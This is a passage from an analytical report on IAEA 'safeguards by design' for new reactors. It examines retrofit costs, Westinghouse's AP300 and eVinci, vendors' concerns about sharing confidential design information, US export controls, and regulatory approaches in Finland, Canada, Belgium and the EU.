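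The complaint is fair but slightly overstated. The IAEA's guide includes drawings of typical camera and seal positions for two reactor layouts, one with the spent fuel pond inside the containment and one with it outside. It also refers readers to another IAEA publication for the size and infrastructure needs of its equipment. The designer of a pressurised water reactor can infer a good deal from these. The guide is little help on backup power, however. It lists the location of the supply and how long it must last as matters for the designer to consider, but the designers at Westinghouse were asking the IAEA where to put the supply and how long it had to last.

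Westinghouse had discussed possible layout changes for cabinets, extra cables and inspectors' access. But Bredenkamp and colleagues write that the effort they can put into such changes is "extremely limited" until the IAEA tells them more about equipment types and locations.

### A design with no owner

The owner normally starts the design information questionnaire. Westinghouse held all the information about the AP300's design, but the reactor had no buyer, so there was no owner to start the process.

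Finding a buyer may not solve this, because a country building its first reactor may have a new State authority that struggles to engage the IAEA early. Bredenkamp, Ezelarab and Grice point out that microreactors such as Westinghouse's eVinci may go to countries that have not yet written the relevant regulations.

Bredenkamp and colleagues want informal exchanges in which the IAEA comments on concepts and drafts. They expect answers would then take weeks, whereas a formal and technically complete submission can take months or years. But according to Whitlock, the agency has no direct channel for starting talks with a private designer, partly because it might appear to favour one competitor over the others. Many designers are also reluctant to share commercially sensitive drawings.

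Since 2018 the IAEA has used its member States' support programmes to get around this. Once a government accepts a task on small modular reactors, IAEA staff can work directly with designers. Each task is meant to produce an internal report, written with the designer, on how to apply safeguards to that technology. When a State later announces that it will build such a reactor, the IAEA can start from the report.

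By the time of Whitlock's 2024 paper, nine countries had accepted the task, including the United States, Russia and China. Progress was slower than the IAEA had expected because companies kept prioritizing other work. Six years after the project began, the most advanced report was nearly complete. The reports leave vendors with some uncertainty, since the IAEA will still decide the safeguards approach at its discretion when a State declares a plant.

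The US support programme could not nominate individual companies, again because of concerns about favouritism, so it arranged general meetings between the industry and the IAEA. Some designers then approached the IAEA themselves. The NNSA introduces American vendors to the IAEA during what it calls basic design, which is early enough to influence the layout if the vendor has not already fixed it.

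Third Way's *Preparing Advanced Nuclear for Global Deployment*, the US think tank's notes from a meeting held alongside the IAEA's 2024 conference on small reactors, also concludes that contact between governments is not enough for so many vendors. But the IAEA's capacity is also limited. Almost a hundred small modular reactor designs were in development in 2024, and Whitlock expected that the agency might have to deal with whole families of reactors together or give priority to the most mature designs. Vendors at the concept stage, when the layout is easiest to change, could then have to wait.

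### Why the IAEA does not publish a specification

In its 2014 guide, the IAEA states that "no single specification exists" for safeguards. It used to apply much the same measures at all plants of a given type. Since the 1990s it has increasingly adapted them to each State, after analysing how that State could obtain material for a weapon. The IAEA cannot do this analysis until the host State is known.

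Safeguards equipment also changes. The guide has photographs of the electronics for gamma-ray measurements from 1987, 2000 and 2013, and each generation is packaged differently. If the IAEA had specified a cabinet for a reactor designed in 1987, the plant might have ended up with a room built around obsolete equipment. The IAEA therefore prefers to describe the problem the designer must solve, such as keeping a crane out of a camera's view, and to leave the solution open during conceptual design.

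Even so, the host State probably matters less to a reactor's layout than these arguments suggest. The IAEA expects the frequency and length of inspections to vary more than what inspectors do. Whitlock likewise assures vendors that the types of measures "do not vary significantly from State to State". If that is right, a light water reactor will need cameras over its fuel pond almost wherever it is built, and countries will differ mostly in the number of visits, which does not affect how many holes the walls need.

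The IAEA could therefore give designers of ordinary light water reactors more figures than it does. It could publish a range, such as the largest cabinet and the heaviest electrical load it expects to install, and still choose particular models later. Bjornard and colleagues proposed something similar in 2010, in which the project team would record such minimum requirements in a "safeguards effectiveness report".

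At the IAEA's 2008 workshop in Vienna, industry representatives asked for requirements that would leave designers free to propose their own methods. Westinghouse's staff have asked for detailed specifications for the AP300, but for the eVinci they have asked for a process that introduces requirements "rather than specific design features". These requests are consistent. Inspectors already know how to monitor a pool of fuel assemblies, so the AP300's designers mainly need dimensions. Nobody has established the best way to monitor a sealed reactor that travels by lorry, as the eVinci would, and a detailed specification could rule out a better method.

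### Spare cables, openings and rooms

The IAEA advises designers who cannot get exact figures to leave room. It recommends reliable power and secure data connections throughout the plant, because these would avoid some of the most expensive parts of a retrofit. Much of the equipment can go outside the containment, since the IAEA usually keeps only the sensors inside and puts the supporting electronics where staff can reach them.

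Spare openings need more care, because the IAEA wants few penetrations in the containment and the pool building. A narrow cable opening is much less of a concern than a hatch, but the designer still has to show that it will stay leak-tight in an accident. A few well-placed openings are therefore better than many speculative ones.

The IAEA estimates that safeguards can cost as little as 0.1% of a nuclear power plant's capital cost if designers address the requirements early. This is a best case, and the IAEA gives no breakdown. The estimate would be $10 million for a $10 billion plant and $1 million for a $1 billion small reactor. The second figure may be too low, because a camera and its cable cost about the same at a small plant as at a large one.

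An invented example shows when spare provisions are worth it. Suppose a retrofit costs $10 million, as in the earlier examples, and causes no delay. Spare provisions cost $500,000 per plant and prevent the retrofit in six cases out of ten. In the other four, the IAEA wants something that does not fit, and the owner pays for the retrofit anyway. In a very compact plant, where leaving room means enlarging a building, the provisions cost $3 million. The table shows the average cost per plant, ignoring discounting.

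| Choice | Plant certain to need safeguards | Plant with a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|
| No provisions | $10.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Provisions costing $500,000 | $4.5 million | $1.7 million |
| Provisions costing $3 million | $7.0 million | $4.2 million |

The cheap provisions pay off if the chance that safeguards will be applied is above about 8%, even though they fail four times in ten. The expensive ones need a chance of at least 50%. This is a problem for designs like the AP300 and the eVinci, whose selling point is their small size. The eVinci has so little spare space that its designers may be unable to accommodate the IAEA's requirements until they know what those requirements are.

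The vendor could also delay fixing the layout until the IAEA provides more detail. At the development spending of $5 million a month assumed earlier, a two-month pause would cost $10 million, as much as the retrofit. Waiting is therefore a poor choice for an ordinary reactor when a reasonable guess costs $500,000. It makes more sense for a reactor whose whole layout might depend on the IAEA's answer, but the wait could then be much longer than two months.

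### An uncertain total cost

Bredenkamp and colleagues write that economic uncertainty may be the greatest risk to safeguards by design for small reactors. They cannot identify all the costs in advance, and problems may appear only when engineers install the equipment. The resulting delays could affect design certification and licensing. Westinghouse wants to sell the AP300 with a known "total cost", which is difficult if the price excludes a system that has not been designed yet.

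The direct cost of safeguards is unlikely to threaten a reactor's business case. Even at ten times the IAEA's best-case share, they would add only 1% to the price of the plant. A late change that reopened the licence would be more serious. The IAEA noted in its 2014 guide that retrofits after approval could affect the licence. For a small reactor with $1 billion of debt at 7%, a three-month delay in starting up would cost about $17 million in interest. A vendor might therefore not know whether safeguards will add $1 million or $20 million, and a cautious buyer would ask who pays the difference.

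Other designers have raised similar concerns with the IAEA. According to Whitlock, they fear paying for early research before they have a customer, when the IAEA's approach may still change and the operator is legally responsible anyway. The IAEA replies that the investment can improve the product and carries little risk because safeguards measures are similar across States. This is a good answer for designers of light water reactors, but it is less reassuring for designers of molten salt reactors, who may have to help develop the instruments. It also doesn't address the split incentive.

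Westinghouse's experience with the eVinci gives some support to the IAEA's view. Early reviews found technical areas that would otherwise have needed fundamental redesign later, although Bredenkamp, Ezelarab and Grice do not give the cost of the reviews or the redesigns.

### The Polish plant and other changes since 2024

Westinghouse has tried to shorten the process by preparing a standard design information questionnaire for the AP1000. It leaves out all site-specific details, which each future owner can add. The company sent it to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission for informal review. It also worked with US national laboratories on a draft questionnaire for the eVinci, and sought an unusual direct agreement that would let it send early designs to the IAEA for comment.

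The standard questionnaire should save a new owner time, but it came too late to influence the AP1000's basic layout. Bredenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that the design was already complete and will still need rework. They think true safeguards by design would have happened earlier.

The three AP1000s planned for Lubiatowo-Kopalino in Poland may be the first to get a full IAEA safeguards system. Westinghouse and the construction company Bechtel signed a contract in September 2023 to finalise the design for that site, and by 2024 Westinghouse was designing the safeguards system. Poland has since begun assessing the reactor's design documentation, according to NucNet's *Approval will mean production of key equipment can begin*. Once manufacturing of key equipment starts, any change that affects it becomes more expensive.

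Westinghouse has asked the US regulator to accept a revised AP1000 design document that uses Vogtle 4, a reactor in Georgia, as the US reference plant, according to World Nuclear News' *Westinghouse sets standards to support fleet-scale AP1000 deployment*. This makes commercial sense because Vogtle 4 is built and running, but the reactor is in a nuclear-weapon State. Westinghouse will have to decide whether to include the Polish safeguards provisions in every AP1000, which would make American customers pay for features they may never use, or maintain a separate export version.

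The IAEA has widened its work with designers. According to Whitlock, Sweden had joined the agency's small-reactor project by October 2024, bringing the number of countries to ten. When the IAEA's safeguards symposium opened in November 2026, the agency's head of safeguards, Massimo Aparo, named closer collaboration with industry and regulators on design as an achievement since 2022 (Xinhua, *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility*, 2026). Madden (2026) described the programme's training day for engineers and designers in *Viewpoint* before the event. In September, the NNSA held its fourth annual workshop for American reactor developers planning to export.

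More meetings do not necessarily produce the figures that designers need. *Bridging the Gap* (2025), a conference abstract about Westinghouse's training of its engineers, still describes the IAEA's guidance as "general in nature", although it reports that the company had discussed the gaps directly with the IAEA and got a positive response. In June 2026, researchers from two US national laboratories presented a "Safeguards-by-Design (SBD) Specifications Checklist" at an American Nuclear Society meeting, in a session listed as *Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy* (2026). The checklist's title suggests that others besides Westinghouse see a need for more precise requirements.

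The Polish plant could help as much as new guidance. Once the IAEA and Poland have agreed on a facility attachment, the next buyer of an AP1000 will have an example to adapt, with known camera positions and cable routes. The AP300 will benefit less, because its buildings are smaller and the same equipment may not fit. Westinghouse is still marketing the AP300, and in August 2026 it signed agreements with the engineering company Amentum to help deploy its reactors, ExchangeMonitor reported. If Westinghouse fixes the AP300's layout before the Polish attachment is ready, its engineers will again have to estimate how much room to leave for safeguards equipment.

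## Why vendors hesitate to share design information

Westinghouse's engineers want to know where the IAEA will put its cameras, and the IAEA needs their drawings before it can tell them. Premise 5 of the cost-saving argument is that a vendor can share those drawings safely. For an ordinary light water reactor, the law allows this and the protections are reasonable. But governments wrote most of those protections for plants that already had an owner, and the protections do less for a start-up that has one new idea and no customer.

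### Commercial secrets, weapons data and help for attackers

Commercial secrets are facts that rivals could use to catch up, such as the recipe for a molten fuel salt. The vendor would lose sales if these facts leaked. Contracts and trade secret law protect them, and the IAEA also has a duty to keep them confidential.

Some design data could help a weapons programme. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist working for a Dutch contractor, copied designs for the centrifuges that enrich uranium, and Pakistan used them to make bomb material. Such a leak threatens the public more than it threatens the vendor's sales, so governments control the data through export licensing and secrecy laws. In the United States, the strictest category is "Restricted Data", which includes information about making weapons and bomb material unless it has been declassified.

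Other details could help an attacker, such as which cables feed the emergency cooling pumps. National security rules usually protect such details. The IAEA's *Security of Nuclear Information*, a guide for States, covers the plant's own staff as well as contractors and other outsiders with legitimate access.

One drawing can raise several of these concerns. A plan of a compact reactor building may show both a clever layout and the weak points of the cooling system. The IAEA's plans are sensitive too, because a map of camera positions also shows which areas the cameras do not cover. Whitlock notes that the safeguards approach for each plant is confidential, though the IAEA can share general good practice. A vendor therefore cannot simply ask to see the approach for a rival's reactor.

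### What US export controls allow

An American vendor might expect export law to stop it from sending a design to an international organisation. The main rule is Part 810 of the Department of Energy's regulations, which controls exports of unclassified nuclear technology and assistance (*Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities*, 2015). It applies to commercial reactors. The department says a transfer can be a document, a computer file or knowledge that someone passes on. Hosting foreign visitors in the United States can also count, according to its *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions*.

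For most reactor designs, though, the rule is a small obstacle. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix A to Part 810* (2015) includes the IAEA in its list of destinations with a general authorisation. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *Department of Energy Issues Final Rule*, says that companies using a general authorisation usually have to report to the Department of Energy but do not need its approval first. Public information is exempt altogether. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Generally authorized activities* also permits work under the agreement by which the IAEA inspects plants in the United States. For goods and technology that the Commerce Department controls, its export bureau, BIS, has a licence exception with a section on IAEA safeguards.

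Sharing the same drawings with the future customer's State authority can be harder than sharing them with the IAEA. The Department of Energy did not extend its general authorisation to Thailand until June 2026. Before then, an American vendor that wanted to brief Thai officials on unpublished reactor technology would normally have needed a specific authorisation. The Secretary of Energy grants these only with the State Department's agreement and after consulting the Defense and Commerce Departments and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Safeguards planning for a real plant involves the State authority as well as the IAEA, so permission to share information with the IAEA alone may not be enough.

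The general authorisation also excludes sensitive nuclear technology, which mainly means enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water production. Light water reactors involve none of these, but a molten salt reactor that cleans its fuel on site might, because the cleaning resembles reprocessing. Classified documents fall under separate rules. The NRC lets companies give some of them to IAEA inspectors under a specific disclosure authorisation, which does not cover Restricted Data. These rules matter much more to the designer of an enrichment plant than to a typical reactor vendor.

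Penalties for breaking export rules may discourage vendors from sharing information even where the rules permit it. Dorawa and Wallace (2023), in *Lessons Learned from Industry Engagement in Export Controls*, a Sandia report, point out that companies face fines for violations and cannot plead ignorance. American reactor vendors have no legal duties on international safeguards, so a company lawyer breaks no law by blocking a meeting in Vienna but could expose the company to a fine by approving the wrong file. A small vendor without an export specialist has good reason to wait until a customer asks.

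### What an early design gives away

A new concept is most useful to competitors while they can still change their own designs. Early drawings show which coolant, fuel and layout the vendor chose, and perhaps which options it rejected. The vendor may not have filed its patents yet. In Europe, an inventor generally loses the right to patent an invention by publishing it before filing, but not by showing it to someone in confidence. Later drawings contain far more detail, but by then the main idea is often in licensing documents and sales brochures, and rivals have settled their own layouts.

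The IAEA needs to know the form, location and flow of nuclear material, but has little use for details such as the turbine's efficiency or the price of a pump. A light water reactor vendor can describe the fuel's route without revealing much, since most such reactors move fuel in similar ways. In a molten salt reactor, however, the way nuclear material flows may be the invention the vendor wants to protect.

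The earlier examples allow a rough estimate of how much risk of a leak a vendor should accept. A vendor that expected to sell five plants spent $2 million on early work and gained $3.6 million, a surplus of $1.6 million. Suppose a leak would cost it one order, worth $27 million in today's money. Sharing is then worthwhile if the chance of a leak is below about 6%. If the vendor could get half of the surplus by following the IAEA's published guidance and sharing nothing, the limit falls to about 3%. For a start-up that would lose $100 million in company value from a leak, the limits are 1.6% and 0.8%. These invented figures show why a start-up might refuse to share design information when an established vendor would agree.

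### Whether early talks commit the vendor

Early designs also change often, and a vendor may worry that showing a feature to the IAEA commits it to keeping that feature, though legally it does not. Whitlock writes that early talks are typically a voluntary technical consultation, not a declaration under the State's safeguards agreement. A relevant change requires an updated questionnaire only after the State makes its formal submission. Inspectors also cannot easily hold up a project. Under an older IAEA safeguards document, the agency may not ask a State to stop building a principal nuclear facility unless the Board of Governors explicitly decides that it should.

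Sharing an early design can still put some practical pressure on a vendor to keep it. Whitlock hopes that the reports IAEA staff write with designers under the national support programmes will record "pre-agreed concepts by all stakeholders". Suppose such a report assumes that inspectors can seal a particular fuel hatch, and the vendor later replaces the hatch with a conveyor. The vendor is free to do this, but the parties must repeat part of the analysis, and a buyer who has seen the earlier concept may ask why it changed. Vendors could reduce this problem by presenting two or three possible layouts and saying which parts are unsettled.

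Some vendors would welcome more commitment from the IAEA. Mayhew reports that designers sometimes approach the agency hoping for a "stamp of approval" to help sell their reactors, but it cannot give one. A vendor that reveals its design early gets advice, but no promise that the advice will still apply when a State declares a plant.

### The confidentiality rules and their limits

The IAEA's model agreement, *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, requires the agency to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets. It also forbids the agency to pass on information it obtains through the agreement to any State, organisation or person, with some exceptions. Under Iran's agreement, for example, specific information may go to the Board of Governors and to staff who need it for their safeguards duties, but only as far as the IAEA's work requires. The Board includes governments whose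 own companies sell reactors.

The IAEA's duty to protect confidential information covers what it obtains "in connection with" carrying out a safeguards agreement. If early talks are not part of a State's declaration, the vendor stays free to change its design, but it could reasonably doubt whether the duty covers what it shares in those talks.

The IAEA fills this gap with promises about how it will handle the data. According to Whitlock, it treats designers' information as highly confidential, as it does comparable information from member States. It stores the data only on its secure internal network, limits who attends meetings and, if necessary, destroys its copies when the work ends. These measures are sensible, but engineers can still remember what they saw, and IAEA staff come from many countries and often go back to jobs there.

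A non-disclosure agreement can make the promises more precise. Whitlock says that designers who approach the IAEA outside a support programme need non-disclosure terms, and Bredenkamp and colleagues suggest agreements among all the organisations involved. But these agreements are hard to enforce. The IAEA has immunity from lawsuits in national courts, so a vendor would need a contract that provides for arbitration or another way to settle disputes. The vendor would also have to prove where any leak came from, which gets harder as the State authority, the operator and outside experts join the talks.

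Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat describe how a State may require the IAEA to examine the most sensitive design information on the State's premises instead of receiving a copy in Vienna. The two sides can put the documents under joint seal so that neither can alter them unnoticed between visits. A State may also ask for a "black box", a separate accounting area around a commercially sensitive part of a plant. Inspectors do not normally enter this area, but they can still check the nuclear material that goes in and comes out.

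In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Communication of information to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* lets a company ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) not to send particularly sensitive information to the IAEA, but the company must identify the document and give full reasons. The NRC weighs the company's competitive position against the US commitment to cooperate with inspectors. If it agrees to the request, it chooses a place where the IAEA can readily examine the information. The company must make a separate request to keep the document from the public.

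This procedure suits a plant that inspectors visit anyway. It is less useful for a design still at the concept stage, because the designer wants the IAEA's specialists to study the drawings repeatedly and suggest changes, which is hard if the drawings are locked in a cabinet in Pennsylvania. Also, only applicants, licence and certificate holders, and others who possess nuclear material can use the rule, so a vendor with no application before the NRC may not qualify.

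### Government partners and neutral meetings

National support programmes bring the designer's own government into the talks as a third party. This does more to solve the problem of favouritism than that of secrecy. The government can vouch for both sides and help with export rules, but it also sees the drawings. That hardly matters to a state-owned company in Russia or China, though a private start-up might mind if its government also funds a competitor. In the United States, the NNSA works directly with developers of small modular reactors and runs a working group that gives companies access to safeguards experts, so a vendor can get a good deal of advice before it sends anything to the IAEA.

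Private organisations can host meetings without taking a side. Mayhew's employer, the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, held three workshops on new technologies between April 2019 and November 2020, and participants valued such groups as a "safe space" for developers and regulators. In 2024, Third Way arranged a private meeting of ambassadors from possible buyer countries, American companies and IAEA staff. The published notes do not attribute remarks to any company.

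These meetings work well for shared questions, such as how much space a cabinet needs. But no vendor will show a new fuel system in front of its rivals and customers, either there or at the industry evening that Madden announced for the IAEA's November 2026 symposium, where companies could exhibit their products. Mayhew accepts that vendors would have to be confident that no proprietary information was at risk, which in practice limits group meetings to general matters and leaves detailed advice to private conversations with the IAEA.

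### Breaches and disputes

Whitlock describes the confidentiality risk as one that designers "perceive" and gives no example of the IAEA leaking a vendor's drawings. But in November 2012 the agency acknowledged that hackers had taken experts' contact details from an old server and posted them online. News organisations have also often quoted its restricted reports on Iran soon after they went to the Board. Neither case involved reactor designs, but a cautious vendor may still ask how well the IAEA can protect its files and who will see them once they reach governments.

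In the best-known dispute over secrecy, Brazil refused in 2004 to let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, saying that it had to protect its technology. Later that year the two sides agreed on a way to verify the plant without giving inspectors a full view of the machines. The episode shows that commercial secrecy can delay safeguards, and that negotiators can find a solution when both sides need one. But Brazil, as a State, had a legal duty to reach an agreement, whereas a vendor that dislikes the terms of an early consultation can decline to take part.

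### How strong the evidence of reluctance is

Most published claims about reluctant vendors come from people who deal with them. Whitlock (2024) writes that "many" designers of small reactors have concerns about sharing proprietary information early, but later says that "some" see a risk. He gives no numbers, names no company and reports no refusals to share information. He lists confidentiality as one of seven obstacles, along with designers' limited knowledge of safeguards and their focus on safety and cost, and does not give it as a reason for the support programmes' slow progress.

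Mayhew also gives more weight to other causes. He writes that most developers of small and advanced reactors either don't know about safeguards requirements or are not considering them, so those that have never thought about the IAEA are not deliberately withholding information from it.

An earlier discussion is consistent with this. *Third International Meeting on Next Generation Safeguards (NGS3)* (Boyer, Durst and colleagues, 2011) summarises a working group on reactors at the 2010 Washington meeting. Industry representatives there raised objections about money and timing. They said that current designs left little room for changes, and they asked what the business case was for features that would seem superfluous in a nuclear-weapon State. The group's 19 participants included staff of the engineering firms Shaw, URS and Enercon, but nobody from a company whose main business was selling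 reactors. Vendors might also be more candid about costs than about secrets when many officials are present.

Dorawa and Wallace interviewed six export control specialists from the US national laboratories and the Energy Department. The interviews were anonymous, which should encourage frankness, but none of the six worked for a reactor vendor, so the study can't show why vendors withhold design information. It does help explain what persuades companies to attend government events, such as quicker access to licensing officials in some countries.

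The vendors that have stated their own views mostly want more contact with the IAEA. Bredenkamp and colleagues, of Westinghouse, ask for precautions to protect proprietary information, but they complain much more about the layers of officials between the company and the IAEA. In a 2023 paper that Mayhew discusses, Westinghouse wanted designers to give the IAEA information at the concept stage without going through the State authority. The company had already done some of this work for its eVinci reactor and concluded that it helped the business case overall.

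Other companies have also shared design information. Newcleo sent its lead-cooled reactor design to Euratom, and the IAEA's support programmes have reached designers of floating plants, molten salt reactors and pebble-bed reactors. GE Vernova, an American reactor company, has published a version of a UK safeguards document marked as non-proprietary. This is an easy way to show regulators and buyers that the company has thought about inspection without revealing its secrets.

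Customers give vendors one reason to take part in safeguards by design. Jo Anna Bredenkamp of Westinghouse told the IAEA that the company has to address potential customers' concerns about safeguards "from the start of the bidding process". This is a vendor's remark on a page that promotes cooperation with the IAEA, so it does not show that any order depended on safeguards. But it suggests that staying silent is bad for business when a company sells abroad.

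The published record also overstates how open vendors are, because a vendor that turned the IAEA down has no reason to write a conference paper about it, and the IAEA would probably not name the company. The available evidence suggests that vendors do fear disclosure, but that ignorance, cost and the lack of a customer are usually bigger obstacles. Fear of disclosure probably matters most for start-ups with unusual fuel, whose designs the IAEA also most needs to see early. The agency could test this without identifying anyone by publishing how many designers its support programmes approached, how many declined, and how many of those cited confidentiality.

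## Why adoption has stayed voluntary

Governments make vendors prove that a reactor is safe before anyone may build it. They could treat safeguards the same way, and then it would matter much less whether early planning was profitable. A few have moved in that direction since 2008, but most of their rules apply to the company that plans to run a plant, so the vendor can usually leave safeguards until later.

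### Who could compel a vendor

The IAEA cannot require vendors to adopt safeguards by design, because its agreements bind States, and it has few other ways to put pressure on vendors. It cannot endorse a design or seem to favour a company, and Mayhew notes that it also lacks the staff and money to approach every designer.

National governments have the power to require safeguards by design. Their support programmes for the IAEA share its reluctance to single out companies, which explains why they don't advise individual firms more actively, but not why there is no general rule, since a rule that covered every applicant would favour nobody.

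A more likely explanation is that the incentive is also split between countries, because the country that licenses a design often isn't the one that would benefit. If the US regulator required every American vendor to plan for IAEA cameras, the vendors would pay, while most of the savings would go to the IAEA and to utilities abroad.

Adoption has also stayed voluntary partly out of habit. *Safety, Security and Safeguards from a Regulatory Perspective* (2023), by the SMR Regulators' Forum, a group of national regulators, gives three reasons why the industry used to leave safeguards until the end of design: the measures were highly standardised, inspectors had nothing to watch until the fuel arrived, and the responsibility lay with a third party, the IAEA. The regulators no longer think this is good enough for small reactors. They recommend that developers approach the IAEA early and put safeguards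 specialists on their design teams, but developers can ignore this advice.

### The Catch-22

Mayhew describes a "Catch-22" in which each party looks to others to put safeguards by design into practice. The IAEA looks to governments and industry, governments look to industry and the IAEA, and industry, if it looks to anyone, looks to the IAEA.

Suppose an American start-up designs a reactor for export that leaves the factory with its fuel sealed inside. The United States does not have to let the IAEA check the fuel before it leaves. The importing State must send the IAEA design information as soon as it decides to build the plant, but the American company owns the drawings. Mayhew asks who would then supply the information, what agreement the importer and the vendor would need, and where they should discuss it, but he has no settled answer. If these questions are not resolved in time, the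 reactor will arrive with a sealed core whose contents inspectors have never verified.

The problem is less of a paradox than its name suggests, because vendors and governments can act alone even if the IAEA is stuck. Westinghouse started by itself with the eVinci, and a government can pass a rule at any time. Each has reasons to wait for someone else, but only governments can change those reasons for every vendor at once. Mayhew's remedies are mostly for governments. He wants them to make safeguards by design a licensing criterion, give the IAEA more money for it, and raise it at the agency's Board of Governors and General Conference. He also asks what domestic obstacles have stopped them so far, but does not answer the question.

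Many vendors may not know there is a problem. Mayhew states, without citing a survey, that most developers of advanced reactors are unaware of safeguards requirements or are not considering them. But industry speakers at an NRC workshop in December 2023 said that American vendors had invested heavily in safety, security and safeguards from the start of their designs, according to *Proceedings of the Workshop on the Integration of Safety, Security, and Safeguards* (Miller, Matrachisia and colleagues, 2024). Both accounts could be right, because "safeguards" at that workshop meant a plant's own control and accounting of its nuclear material, which American law requires. A vendor could work hard on that without considering IAEA monitoring equipment such as cameras.

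### How safety by design became a standard

In 2008 the US Department of Energy (DOE) issued a standard, DOE-STD-1189, that requires the contractors who design and run nuclear plants on its sites to plan for safety early in design. The standard concerns accidents, so DOE's experience applies to safeguards only where the organisational problem is the same. Hockert and Burbank (2010) looked for such similarities on behalf of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in *Safeguard By Design Lessons Learned from DOE Experience Integrating Safety into Design*.

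The standard sets out a sequence of early decisions:

1. Before conceptual design begins, DOE writes down how rigorous it expects the safety work to be.
2. Early in conceptual design, the project team submits a safety strategy for DOE's approval. A group that includes safety specialists and lead designers oversees the work from then on.
3. At the end of conceptual design, DOE reviews a safety report and decides whether to approve it.

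Two pressures led to this. Studies of why large DOE projects had run late and over budget persuaded senior officials that safety expectations had to come earlier. From December 2005, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body, also held public meetings about how DOE handled safety in design. That month, DOE's deputy secretary ordered a revision of the rules. Hockert and Burbank write that senior management was so committed to the standard that the effort "could not be permitted to fail".

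DOE had planned to issue the standard in 2006, but *Review and Analysis of Development of "Safety by Design" Requirements* (Hockert and Vance, 2009) found that the process took far longer than anyone expected. Project managers decide when design work happens and who joins the team, but they paid little attention to the standard because they saw it as a matter for designers. The draft went out in March 2007 with hardly any input from them, and DOE needed almost a year to deal with the comments and make substantial changes. Brad Evans, who led the contractors' side of the drafting, later suggested that the standard's title should have mentioned project management instead of design.

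Hockert and Burbank found no comparable commitment to safeguards from senior managers. They also found very little interest among DOE contractors in a process that covered only IAEA safeguards, because the IAEA inspects very few DOE plants. Hockert and Burbank doubted that the department could establish such a process. Contractors did want a single process for protecting nuclear material and accounting for it under DOE's own rules, and Hockert and Burbank thought that international safeguards could be added to that at little cost.

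These findings come from one department in a nuclear-weapon State, and Hockert and Burbank recommended checking them against other organisations. A regulator in Finland or Canada, where every reactor comes under safeguards, has better reasons to act. The study shows how to make early planning compulsory, but not whether doing so saves money, because it gives no figure for what the safety standard saved.

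DOE was also the customer, which gave it an advantage that no nuclear regulator has over a commercial vendor. In the current version of the standard, DOE (2016) explains that its technical standards bind contractors only when a contract requires them, so the rule that advocates of safeguards by design cite as a model is legally a buyer's specification.

### What governments required by 2026

Mayhew wrote in 2024 that no State was on record as requiring its designers to implement safeguards by design as part of licensing. That was roughly true at the time, but two countries had come close to requiring it.

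*Design of reactor facilities* (2023), from the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), states that a new reactor's design and design process "shall ensure compliance" with Canada's safeguards agreement with the IAEA. This includes providing room for permanent safeguards equipment and the services it needs. The document recommends doing this early but does not require it, so an applicant could comply with a late and expensive change. CNSC describes early integration as a well-established practice in the Canadian industry, and a 2008 CNSC design document already covered the connection between plant design and safeguards.

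Canada also has experience of adding safeguards after reactors are built. Its operators are fitting extra IAEA monitoring equipment at 19 CANDU reactors to follow spent fuel as it moves into dry storage, which may reduce the need for about 30 unannounced inspections a year. Kanasewich, in *Canada's Experience with Safeguards-By-Design (SBD) for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)*, expects the project to take five years and cost "several millions of dollars". The reactors differ in age and layout, so each site needs different equipment, and the IAEA, the regulator and the operators have to negotiate who pays for each installation.

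Kanasewich, who directs international safeguards at CNSC, offers this as an example of high retrofit costs. But if "several" means at most nine, the average is under $500,000 a reactor, less than 5% of the $10 million retrofit in the earlier invented examples. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the project covers only one part of safeguards at each plant, but it suggests why a vendor of ordinary reactors may not worry much about retrofits.

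Finland made it compulsory for operators to provide design information early. STUK and FANC, the Finnish and Belgian nuclear regulators, say in their white paper *Safeguards by Design* that the Olkiluoto 3 reactor prompted the change. Inspectors there had seals in hard-to-reach places, and strict computer security rules made it difficult to send their data off site. Finland revised its nuclear legislation in 2008, and since 2011 STUK's regulations have required an operator to provide preliminary design information within 60 days after parliament ratifies the decision in principle to build a plant. One aim is to encourage operators to mention safeguards when they invite bids.

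Fennovoima, a Finnish company planning a Russian-designed reactor, discussed safeguards regularly with its supplier and reported on progress to STUK, the Finnish nuclear regulator. Fennovoima cancelled the contract in 2022, so the results can't be judged from a finished plant.

Belgium has relied on recommendations. Before an operator began designing new spent fuel stores for the Doel and Tihange power stations, FANC sent it a note explaining what the agency expected on safety, security and safeguards. The operator replied during pre-licensing with a file describing the provisions it had chosen. The note had no legal force, but few companies would ignore one from the authority that would later judge their project.

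STUK and FANC also report that, unless a law or the regulator intervenes, operators usually send all their design information at once, close to the deadline. The two regulators think this looks like the economical choice in the short term to a company that knows little about safeguards. Late safeguards cost operators far more than vendors, so if the prospect of savings doesn't persuade operators to act earlier, it is unlikely to persuade vendors.

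### The new Euratom rule

The biggest change since Mayhew's paper has come from the European Union. Its previous regulation, No 302/2005, required preliminary information about a major plant no later than 200 days before construction, by which time the design was largely complete. The replacement, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025), has applied since 6 July 2025. The European Commission (2025) lists safeguards by design among the regulation's main changes.

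Operators of major new plants must now send a preliminary declaration as soon as they have defined the main design options, and no later than their first application for a construction licence. They must also declare any significant later changes to the design. Commission inspectors have six months to send initial observations or ask for more information. The deadline puts some pressure on the inspectors as well as the operator, although the Commission acknowledges that its feedback often depends on third parties.

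The regulation places a limited duty on operators. Early on, an operator must report the plant's location, type, purpose and capacity, and who owns and runs it. Drawings of how nuclear material will move through the plant, which inspectors need most, are optional ("may also be provided"). The operator must declare the design but does not have to change it in response to the inspectors' first comments. The Commission settles the binding details for each plant later, after consulting the operator. The regulation also offers no money for acting early, since the Commission reimburses special services only under an agreement and won't pay for work done before it is signed.

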